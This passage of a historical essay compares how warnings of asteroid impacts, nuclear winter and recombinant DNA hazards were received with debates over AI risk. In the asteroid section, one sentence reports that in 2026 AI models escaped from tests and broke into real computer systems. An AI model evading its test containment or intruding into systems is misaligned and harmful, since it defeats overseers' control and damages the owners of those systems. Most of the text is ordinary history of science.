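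### Early warnings and craters

In 1932 astronomers discovered the first asteroid whose orbit crosses the Earth's. By 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard had written about the danger of one a few miles wide hitting the planet. Ralph Baldwin in 1949 and Ernst Öpik in 1957 also recognized that such impacts would be enormous but rare. Chapman says later analyses added nothing fundamental to their conclusions. Öpik and the Nobel laureate Harold Urey suggested that impacts had caused mass extinctions, but other scientists ignored the idea.

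In the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT worked out how to stop an asteroid. According to National Geographic, the students arrived with an "almost cynical attitude". Their instructor told them to suppose that the asteroid Icarus would strike the Atlantic in June 1968 with the force of 500 billion tons of TNT, and gave them 70 weeks to prevent it with existing technology. They published their plan, which Chapman says "led nowhere".

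Space exploration then provided much better evidence. Spacecraft photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and astronauts brought back Moon rocks that scientists could date. Scientists could work out how often large objects hit the Moon and the Earth by counting the craters on a surface of known age. Eugene Shoemaker and other geologists also showed that Meteor Crater in Arizona and several similar craters came from impacts.

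In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues argued in *Science* that an asteroid about six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. They had found a rock layer in Italy that was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. In 1991 geologists recognized a huge buried crater in Mexico as the site of the impact.

### From Snowmass to Congress

People could accept that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs without worrying about the next one. In July 1981, Shoemaker chaired a NASA workshop on the present danger in Snowmass, Colorado. Astronomers, engineers and military experts estimated the risk to civilization and discussed how to find a threatening object and destroy it. They drafted a 90-page report that was never published. Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that Shoemaker had been too busy to finish it, though some people suspected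 that NASA had held it back because it discussed nuclear weapons in space.

Chapman met more resistance from conference organizers and editors. In 1988 he and the astronomer David Morrison proposed a contribution about the present danger of impacts for a major conference on the dinosaurs' extinction. The organizers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of the past. After an appeal they allowed a poster but no talk. *Science* later declined to send the two men's article out for review, and *Nature* published it in 1994. According to Chapman, the first technical article on the hazard in a peer-reviewed journal appeared in 1992, so until then the subject was fringe by Gradowski's measure, although the astronomy behind it was sound.

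By then the main professional society for aerospace engineers had already lobbied Congress. In September 1990, at the request of George Brown, a California Democrat, a House committee directed NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and deflect them. The committee reasoned that the chances of an impact were "extremely small" but the consequences "extremely large".

Morrison led the study on finding asteroids, which was published in 1992 as the Spaceguard Survey and named after a project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. It proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, and would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide in 25 years. Time's *Look Out* remarked that NASA's proposals had "the ring of science fiction", but told readers they were closer to reality than most people realized.

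### Expected deaths per year

A disaster that happens once in hundreds of thousands of years is hard to compare with earthquakes or smoking. Astronomers made the comparison by calculating average deaths per year, dividing the number of people an impact would kill by the number of years between impacts.

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, assumed one global catastrophe every 500,000 years and 1.5 billion deaths, mostly from starvation and disease after dust had darkened the sky. Dividing 1.5 billion by 500,000 gives 3,000 deaths a year. The frequency came from craters and asteroid counts, but they called the death toll "highly uncertain", because nobody knew how harvests and governments would hold up. With the same frequency, other death tolls give very different averages:

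| Assumed deaths in one impact | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 300 |
| 1.5 billion | 3,000 |
| 5.6 billion (roughly everyone alive in 1994) | 11,200 |

Experts' own figures varied about as much. Chapman put the average at hundreds of deaths a year. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, estimated each person's annual risk at about one in a million, or perhaps a half or a third of that, which would mean 2,000 to 6,500 deaths a year in the population of the time.

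The case for a search held whichever figure was right. The Spaceguard proposal would cost about $300 million over 25 years, or $12 million a year. Even at 300 expected deaths a year, that is $40,000 per death, far less than rich countries routinely spend to prevent a traffic death. This excludes the cost of deflecting an asteroid, which governments would have to pay only if the search found one on a collision course.

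The same arithmetic made the asteroid threat look smaller when Sagan and Ostro compared it with tobacco, which killed about 3 million people a year, a thousand times their average for impacts. They considered the objection that the end of civilization is a different kind of disaster, and replied that anyone who argues this must also consider other dangers that could end civilization. Their examples included new pandemics and runaway global warming, but not AI.

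Morrison thought the annual average was meaningless to most people, since the number of deaths is zero in nearly every year. People need to know whether a particular asteroid will hit Earth, and astronomers can find out with telescopes. He estimated that after astronomers had found 90% of the large asteroids, the undiscovered ones would account for an average of roughly 100 deaths a year. The search can therefore lower the estimated risk without deflecting any asteroids, by showing that most of them will miss.

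### Astronomers and weapons scientists

NASA's second study, on deflection, badly damaged the subject's reputation. Its workshop took place in early 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Prominent participants included Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, and his protégé Lowell Wood, both advocates of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program to shoot down missiles from space. Wood had argued that very small asteroids were a great danger, a claim that suited technology designed to hit missiles. According to Chapman, such asteroids burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Teller wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb.

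Reporters investigated because the organizers had kept them out of the workshop. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Critics suspected that weapons scientists wanted a new enemy after the Cold War and that astronomers wanted new telescopes. Chapman asked the organizers to take his name off the workshop's report. NASA did little more than Congress required, and the $1.5 million it had reportedly set aside for the search shrank to less than $500,000.

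Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, argues in *Colliding Worlds* (2007) that the astronomers' own storytelling helped to draw them towards the people who had the weapons, despite their misgivings about putting weapons in space. In her account, the astronomers presented asteroids through stories in which technology saves the world, and such stories had to end with somebody destroying or diverting the asteroid.

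Fiction influenced the field. The name Spaceguard came from fiction, and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford responded to the 1994 comet collision with an essay proposing a "Strategic Defense Initiative for the Eco-System" (Benford, in *The Big Wham*). Astronomers kept meeting weapons scientists after the embarrassment at Los Alamos, and Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller.

But there are more ordinary explanations for the meetings. Congress had asked for a study of deflection, and nuclear explosives are an obvious option to study. Green reports in *Planetary Defense* that most scientists now seem to consider them the best or only defence in extreme cases. Many astronomers also resisted the ending that Mellor thinks their stories required. Chapman and Morrison told the Los Alamos meeting that small objects were no significant hazard. Sagan and Ostro opposed building a deflection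 system before astronomers had found a threatening asteroid, because the same technology could steer a harmless one into the Earth. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin write in *Enabling planetary defense* that practical obstacles have since mostly discredited that fear. Mellor's argument explains the appeal of rescue plans more convincingly than it explains why astronomers worked with these particular partners.

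### The comet that hit Jupiter

In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Chapman writes that this led the public to see the danger as a real possibility rather than a "theoretical curiosity". Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, describe the program as coming in the aftermath of the comet's impact.

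The collision with Jupiter made it much harder to dismiss impacts as fiction, though it revealed little about the risk on Earth, because objects hit Jupiter at least a thousand times as often. While fragments were still falling, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids.

The effect soon wore off. Shoemaker's committee designed a ten-year search for about $60 million. NASA sent the plan to Congress in August 1995, but because of budget pressure it recommended against starting the search. Congress held no hearings on the plan. By then Republicans had taken control of the House, and Brown's aide Terry Dawson, who had kept the subject alive there, was gone.

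### The false alarm of 1998

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to Earth in October 2028. The asteroid was one or two kilometres wide, roughly large enough to threaten civilization. In a note for the press, Marsden wrote that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". He gave no probability, but other astronomers calculated from his figures that the chance of a collision was at least one in a thousand.

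According to *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999), Marsden had asked no outside scientist to check his work and, as usual, had withheld the newest measurements from colleagues. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that even observations from before early February put the chance of impact at effectively zero. The correction came a day after the warning, and the radio commentator Daniel Schorr asked, "couldn't they have waited a few days before scaring us half to death?"

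Chapman thinks astronomers lost some credibility by appearing to cry wolf. Marsden had already made a mistaken comet prediction in 1992, which *Newsweek* covered under the title "Doomsday Science". Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, were due out that summer, and an Associated Press reporter pursued a baseless suspicion that Marsden had staged the scare to promote one of them.

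The embarrassment nevertheless helped the search by prompting hearings in May, at which members of both parties criticized NASA for neglecting the danger. NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years, and said it would roughly double its spending on the search, which had been less than $2 million a year. Landis and colleagues report that astronomers reached the 90% mark by the end of 2010.

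Astronomers also changed how they announced possible impacts. In 1999 they began using the Torino scale, which rates each object by how likely it is to hit and how much damage it would do. The Weather Network's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 now poses no significant threat to Earth* (2025) explains that level 1 is a routine discovery and level 3 deserves astronomers' attention. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which the United Nations endorses, later adopted a rule to issue a formal notice when the chance of impact reaches 1%.

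People still laughed at asteroid warnings long after the funding began. *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (Lyman, 2003) quoted Stefan Michalowski of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, as saying that the giggle factor was still "the biggest barrier". In September 2003, after another brief scare, Spiked's *Near Earth, but far out* (2003) mocked Britain's official asteroid information centre as the "most bizarre branch of the British state".

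Funding did not always follow concern about the danger. NASA's budget for the search rose from under $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, which The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* attributes to a change in exploration policy. Political interest did grow after February 2013, when an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured more than 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass.

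### DART and asteroid 2024 YR4

On 26 September 2022 NASA tested a defence that needs no bomb by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The crash changed Dimorphos's orbit. With enough warning, a real defence would need only a small push. Morrison calculates that delaying or advancing an asteroid's arrival by eight minutes would make it miss the Earth.

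Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* put its width at 40 to 90 metres, enough to devastate a local area but not to threaten civilization. The published odds of an impact in December 2032 rose from 1.2% to a peak of 3.1% on 18 February 2025, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025). NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that this was the highest impact probability NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The odds halved the next day and had fallen to 0.004% by the International Asteroid Warning Network's final notice (IAWN, 2025).

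When an asteroid is going to narrowly miss the Earth, it is normal for the estimated odds of impact to rise for weeks and then collapse, though this looks like a blunder. Suppose the first observations leave 100 equally likely positions for the asteroid on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth occupies one of them, so the chance of impact is 1%. Better observations rule out 68 positions but not the Earth's, and the chance rises to 1 in 32, or about 3.1%. The next observations rule out the Earth's position too, and the chance falls to zero. The 3.1% was correct for the evidence astronomers had at the time, whereas Marsden's warning in 1998 was wrong even for the evidence he had.

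Governments have accepted more responsibility for finding dangerous asteroids than for acting against them. Kendal and colleagues note that no country has a clear mandate to deflect an asteroid and that the international bodies' recommendations aren't binding. They describe the response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 as "the activation of a plan to make a plan".

### How AI differs from asteroids

Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike by counting craters. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, so the expected-deaths calculation has to start from a p(doom) estimate, which is a personal judgement. Further observation also shows whether a particular asteroid will hit Earth, usually within weeks, but AI sceptics and worried participants still disagreed widely about the risk after eight weeks of structured argument in 2023.

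AI also has no visible precedent comparable to the dinosaurs' extinction or the black spots on Jupiter. The closest events came in 2026, when AI models escaped from tests and broke into real computer systems. They show that models can get around restrictions, but not that a model could kill millions of people or permanently escape human control.

Perhaps the most important difference for politicians is that no industry produces asteroids. The search cost NASA a few million dollars a year and restricted nobody's business, and the main objectors were other planetary astronomers competing for the same grants. Slowing AI would cost some of the world's most valuable companies a lot of money, and governments depend on those companies for much of their information about the danger.

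Asteroid impact and AI catastrophe do have much in common. No living person has experienced either, so people rely partly on films to picture them. The argument for acting on both is that even a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention, and people laughed at both warnings before examining them. Critics also suspected those who gave the warnings of exaggerating for gain. They called Coxon's resignation a marketing ploy, much as Marsden's critics had suspected him of promoting a film.

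## Nuclear winter: a finding tied to a political side

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who co-wrote the 1994 estimate of average deaths from asteroid impacts, had earlier warned that nuclear war could cause human extinction. In 1983 he and four colleagues calculated that smoke from such a war could darken and freeze much of the Earth. Sagan presented this as a reason to dismantle most of the world's nuclear weapons, and from then on many people's opinion of the calculation matched their opinion of the weapons.

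### How burning cities could cause a famine

Nobody can safely test nuclear winter, so researchers divide it into steps and study each one. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, review the sequence:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. The amount that burns depends on the targets, the weather, and how much wood, plastic and fuel the cities contain.
2. The fires produce smoke. Part of it is soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight very well.
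3. Heat carries the smoke upwards. It rises much higher if the fires merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire that draws in wind from all sides.
4. Sunlight warms the soot, which can lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower air, but soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years.
5. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so the ground cools and less rain falls.
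6. Harvests fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

A small drop in temperature can do great damage. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) gave the example of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which cooled the world by only about 1°C but caused hard freezes the following year. He wrote that a cooling of that size would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada.

### From ozone to smoke

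In 1982 the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* planned a special issue on nuclear war and asked the chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the atmosphere. According to Martin, a sociologist of science who studied the dispute, Crutzen and his co-author John Birks began with the ozone layer. The journalist Jonathan Schell had recently argued that nuclear war could destroy the ozone layer and so cause human extinction. Crutzen and Birks found no significant ozone loss, because armies had replaced their largest bombs with smaller ones that would send less ozone-destroying gas into the stratosphere. But they also considered smoke, and quick calculations showed that it could absorb a large fraction of sunlight. They didn't estimate how much colder the ground would get.

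Sagan, Brian Toon and James Pollack already had a method for calculating how dust cools a planet. They developed it after the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars in 1971 during a global dust storm and measured a much colder surface than usual, and they checked it against volcanic eruptions on Earth. Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman joined them for the study of nuclear war, *Nuclear winter* (1983), usually called TTAPS after the five authors' initials.

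The main scenario in "Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (1983) was a 5,000-megaton war, with a fifth of the explosive power used on cities and industry. In that scenario, sunlight at the ground fell to a few percent of normal. Inland temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell to about −25°C, nearly 40°C below average, and stayed below freezing for months.

In the most surprising result, a war of only 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, caused almost as much cold and darkness as a much larger one. Sagan inferred that the effects quickly became severe above a rough threshold of a few hundred explosions over cities. However, the 100-megaton scenario assumed 1,000 small bombs, all exploding over city centres. Martin points out that any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn far fewer cities and probably cause little cooling.

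The model was also very simple. Its only dimension was height, so winds couldn't carry smoke sideways or bring in warmer air from the sea. Sagan estimated that including the winds would reduce the cooling by about 30%, but he left the correction out "to provide a small margin of safety", so the published temperatures weren't his best estimate. He also left out some effects that could have made the cold last longer.

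### Publicity before publication

About 100 scientists examined the results at a private meeting in April 1983. Sagan announced them to the public on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million. A conference with press coverage opened in Washington the next day. The paper didn't appear in *Science* until 23 December.

In his *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) wrote that there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". The support for this was weak. A companion paper in *Science* by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and others raised the possibility of extinction in its summary and conclusion but, as Martin notes, never discussed it in the main text or explained how everyone would die. Martin's counterexample to the claim that everyone would die is Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power and many sheep.

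In a policy article in *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan called it an "apparently inescapable conclusion" that countries must quickly cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. He put that level at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them.

President Ronald Reagan was then building up American nuclear forces. Sagan's finding suggested that a successful first strike could ruin the attacker even without retaliation. NTI's *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (2023), based partly on declassified documents, reports that some American defence officials feared the finding would make nuclear deterrence less credible.

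Yet parts of the government studied or acknowledged the danger. The historian Lawrence Badash (2009), summarizing his book *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, writes that NASA cautioned its scientists not to talk about nuclear war, while the Defense Department paid for much of the research "quietly and with integrity". In 1983 the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory calculated in an internal study that a full-scale war could cool continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive report republished by Portside (2024). In February 1985, in remarks shown by Retro Report, Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and said that many reputable scientists expected such a war to have no winner.

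The Reagan administration eventually accepted that the effect was real and claimed that its own policies were the remedy. According to the historian Paul Rubinson, cited by Scouras and colleagues, Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his missile defence program. The Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that the finding strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which it intended to do by keeping a strong deterrent. Soviet officials cited nuclear winter as a reason for Washington to accept all their arms control proposals, although a witness told Congress that there was no public sign it had changed Soviet strategy. Since people used the finding to support all of these policies, none of them could have followed from the finding alone.

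### Technical criticism and attacks on motives

Other scientists soon tested the result with better models. The National Research Council, which advises the American government, reported in 1985 that severe cooling across much of the northern temperate zone was a clear possibility, but that the uncertainties were very large. An international study by 300 scientists appeared the same year, and the meteorologist Thomas Malone wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, a 1989 letter to *The Scientist*, that it had resolved the scientific issue.

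The most damaging technical criticism came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists who had done some of the early research on nuclear winter. Their three-dimensional model included winds and the heat stored in the oceans, and it produced much less cooling than TTAPS. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986), published in *Foreign Affairs*, judged the original apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable. Thompson and Schneider preferred the term "nuclear autumn" but denied that they were rejecting the basic theory. Even autumn temperatures in July could cause a famine. Sagan's article had estimated that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn.

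In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in *The Wall Street Journal* in November 1986, Russell Seitz wrote that the theory had been "laid to rest" beside the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". He opened with Sagan's statement that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. It was fair to hold Sagan to that standard, especially on the 100-megaton war. The comparison with the "Population Bomb", the title of a book by Ehrlich, was guilt by association and had no bearing on the effects of smoke.

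Other critics questioned the scientists' motives. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) accused the theory's "propagators" of using it to promote causes such as unilateral disarmament. Edward Teller, whose laboratory designed nuclear weapons, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He argued that too much was uncertain, but didn't contradict the prediction of cooling. Some academics also thought the publicity was dishonest. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a polemic, quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel's 1986 remark that the subject was notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity".

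Martin found that people's earlier opinions predicted their positions on nuclear winter quite well. Ehrlich had warned of environmental disasters for years. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, who urged caution about nuclear winter, had long criticized such warnings. The two sides also disagreed about what needed proving. TTAPS and Ehrlich's group aimed to show that a terrible outcome was possible, while the critics wanted to know which outcome was most likely. Both aims were reasonable, but showing that the most likely outcome was milder didn't refute the claim that a worse one was possible.

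### The Kuwait oil fires

Early in 1991 Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of southern Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and some burned until November. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not damage Asian harvests. Sagan later acknowledged the mistake in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

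The fires tested only whether smoke from burning wells would rise high enough to stay in the air. *Nuclear winter scepticism*, a forum discussion, includes the argument that narrow plumes from separate wells mix with the surrounding air and stop rising, while a whole city burning at once could push smoke much higher. The failed forecast is therefore weak evidence against nuclear winter, and better evidence that Sagan was overconfident about how high smoke rises, one of the most uncertain parts of TTAPS.

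### Smaller wars and the dispute over soot

Research nearly stopped between 1994 and 2006. In 2007 Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and their colleagues used modern climate models to study a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 bombs, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They found that global temperatures would fall by about 1.25°C for several years and rainfall by about 10%. For a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, they found that global temperatures would fall by 7 to 8°C.

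Open Philanthropy, which also paid for early AI safety research, later funded studies of how nuclear war would affect food supplies. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock, Toon and others estimated that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

In 2019 the same group repeated the American-Russian calculation with a different climate model and got similar results. This supports the estimate of how the climate would respond to that much soot, but it doesn't show that a war would put that much into the stratosphere, because the researchers assumed that amount.

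That assumption is the main point in dispute. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires themselves for the war between India and Pakistan. They used the same climate model as an earlier study that had found up to 1.6°C of cooling. But much less of their soot reached the stratosphere, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulated fire wasn't typical of a dense Indian or Pakistani city, which would contain more fuel and might develop a firestorm. Other researchers have since criticized the Los Alamos simulation for leaving out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, which helps smoke rise.

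In a 2020 Livermore study, the simulated smoke rose higher than in the Los Alamos study, but the cooling didn't last as long as Robock and Toon's group had found.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have found severe effects, while those at weapons laboratories have doubted them. Ross was writing for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns to reduce nuclear arsenals. The pattern is real but has important exceptions. The weapons laboratory at Livermore predicted severe cooling in an internal 1983 study, and its 2020 study found a larger effect than Los Alamos had. Ross also observes that scientists at the weapons laboratories call their civilian colleagues "the nuclear winter community", as if they were a separate group. Both that label and Ross's own use of "independent scientists" for only one side are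 examples of boundary-work.

Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence, and their committee published its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The report traces the effects of nuclear war from the explosions to the consequences for society and lists what is unknown at each step. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much any particular war would cool the world. It found some of the largest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios so that researchers could see why their results differ.

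Uncertainties multiply from one step to the next. The amount of soot in the stratosphere is roughly the amount of fuel burned, times the share that becomes soot, times the share of that soot that rises high enough. If estimates of each of these could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, even a perfect climate model could start from a soot estimate eight times too high or too low.

### Whether credibility fell further than the evidence

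Scouras and colleagues conclude that government interest in nuclear winter collapsed even though nobody had disproved the central finding, that a nuclear war could fundamentally change the climate. They attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also mention impractical remedies, scientific uncertainty and the mixing of science with politics. Badash adds budget cuts, the Kuwait fires and distrust of computer models, which were a new kind of evidence.

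The end of the Cold War can only partly explain why attention to nuclear winter faded. In the literature Scouras and colleagues reviewed, publications had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, while the superpowers still had enormous arsenals. The end of the Cold War can better explain why research then stopped for more than a decade, but it can't explain why Congress held no hearings on the new studies after 2007, even as relations with Russia and China worsened.

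The evidence also weakened, so some loss of credibility was justified. Models from the early 1990s predicted that land would cool by 10 to 20°C, compared with nearly 40°C in TTAPS. *Climate and Smoke* (1990), by Turco, Toon and colleagues, described the changes in predicted effects since 1983 as "relatively minor", which understates them. The claims Sagan had publicized most, the 100-megaton winter and human extinction, held up worst, and people had good reason to stop believing them.

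The claim that a large nuclear war could cause worldwide famine held up much better, and an obituary like Seitz's was unjustified for it. Officials, though, lost interest in nuclear winter more than they lost belief in it. Reagan's administration accepted that it was possible and rejected only Sagan's remedy. In much of the public debate, nuclear winter did lose more credibility than the evidence warranted, but that alone can't explain why governments did so little.

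Sagan's policy demand probably made the technical corrections more damaging. He based the demand on a threshold, so any sign that the threshold was wrong also weakened his case for disarmament. This gave opponents of disarmament a reason to look for errors in it. If he had published a wide range of temperatures and said he was using the colder end as a precaution, a milder result would have looked less like a retreat. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can have the same problem when they combine an untestable model with a call for a pause.

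Avoiding publicity also has drawbacks. In the mid-1970s, scientists who found that nuclear war could destroy the ozone layer ran no big media campaign, and Martin reports that they got comparatively little attention. The peace movement was also weak then, so the lack of a campaign may not fully explain this. Still, Sagan's publicity helped bring about hearings, government funding and the international studies that corrected his claims.

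### The United Nations panel

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of the subject since 1988. According to UNA-UK, 144 countries voted in favour. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reported that China voted for the panel, the United States abstained, and only Britain, France and Russia, all nuclear powers, voted against.

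The panel's 21 members include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, one of the sceptical laboratories, and Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quoted Tomonaga as hoping to show "through the power of science" that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", though even the estimate of five billion deaths would leave a few billion survivors. The panel was still consulting governments and experts in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026), and its report is due in 2027.

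## Recombinant DNA: a danger raised and then played down by biologists

Nine years before Carl Sagan announced nuclear winter in a Sunday newspaper supplement and tied it to a demand for disarmament, eleven American biologists published a warning in *Science* about recombinant DNA research in their own laboratories. They asked colleagues only to put off two kinds of experiment, and researchers around the world complied. Within eight months of the warning, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had adopted safety rules that biologists wrote. By late 1977, some of the people who had raised the alarm were saying they had exaggerated the danger.

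### Gene splicing and the feared accident

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. Biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s with restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular points. One of them, EcoRI, leaves short overhanging ends that stick to any other DNA it has cut. A researcher can use it to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, splice in a gene from a toad or a virus, and return the plasmid to a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the new gene whenever it divides.

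Biologists usually put spliced DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his group considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, telephoned to object that the altered bacteria might plant "a slow-ticking cancer time bomb in the human gut", as Time's *Doomsday* put it. Berg dropped the experiment. Other biologists worried about bacteria that would make toxins or resist antibiotics.

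For such an accident to become an epidemic, a laboratory worker had to swallow or inhale the bacteria. The bacteria had to survive in the gut, or at least pass their plasmid to the ordinary bacteria living there. The foreign genes had to do harm, and the bacteria carrying them had to spread to other people. Strong evidence against any one of these steps would suggest that an epidemic was unlikely.

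Laboratory habits made it plausible that a worker would be infected. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes researchers handling viruses on open tables and sucking cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Donald Fredrickson reconstructed these early events from records and interviews. He became director of the NIH in 1975 and oversaw the safety rules that followed, so he had a stake in how people judged them. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder, who recalled that most of the early gene splicers had "very little microbiological training".

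### Two letters and a pause

Biologists had already been discussing these hazards privately. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how about 80 people at a Sicilian summer school in 1971 drank beer and argued until midnight after Berg lectured on his plans. The first formal warning came in June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told participants that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. The next morning, in about half an hour, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the hazards. *Science* published their letter making the request in September.

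The academy chose Berg to lead the committee. He learned that scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up, and Time quotes him as "really shocked". In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the danger or found ways to contain it. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked the NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

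Every laboratory seems to have complied with the request, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It helped that the request came from scientists including James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, as well as Boyer and Cohen, so nobody could say that they didn't understand gene splicing. They were also giving up experiments of their own, and they asked for little. Molecular biologists could hardly dismiss the inventors of the technique as outsiders, as AI researchers could with Good and Bostrom.

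They feared an accidental epidemic, but their expertise was in molecules. In Collins and Evans's terms, they had contributory expertise in making the bacteria but mostly not in how bacteria spread. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal infection for Britain's public health laboratories, wrote to *Nature* that he wished they had presented their statement "less pompously".

### The Asilomar meeting

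About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose them, and nearly all were molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told the participants that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

They found it hard to agree. When one working group proposed an elaborate set of restrictions, Anderson asked which of its members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Watson called for an end to the pause. Maxine Singer, another organizer, asked him what had changed in six months.

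Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, broke the deadlock by promoting the idea that researchers could not only seal the laboratory but also cripple the bacteria so that they would die outside it. This "biological containment" didn't depend on everyone following the rules perfectly. On the third evening, lawyers explained how an injured worker might sue and how government agencies might step in. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organizers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a show of hands just before lunch. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he hadn't seen the final wording.

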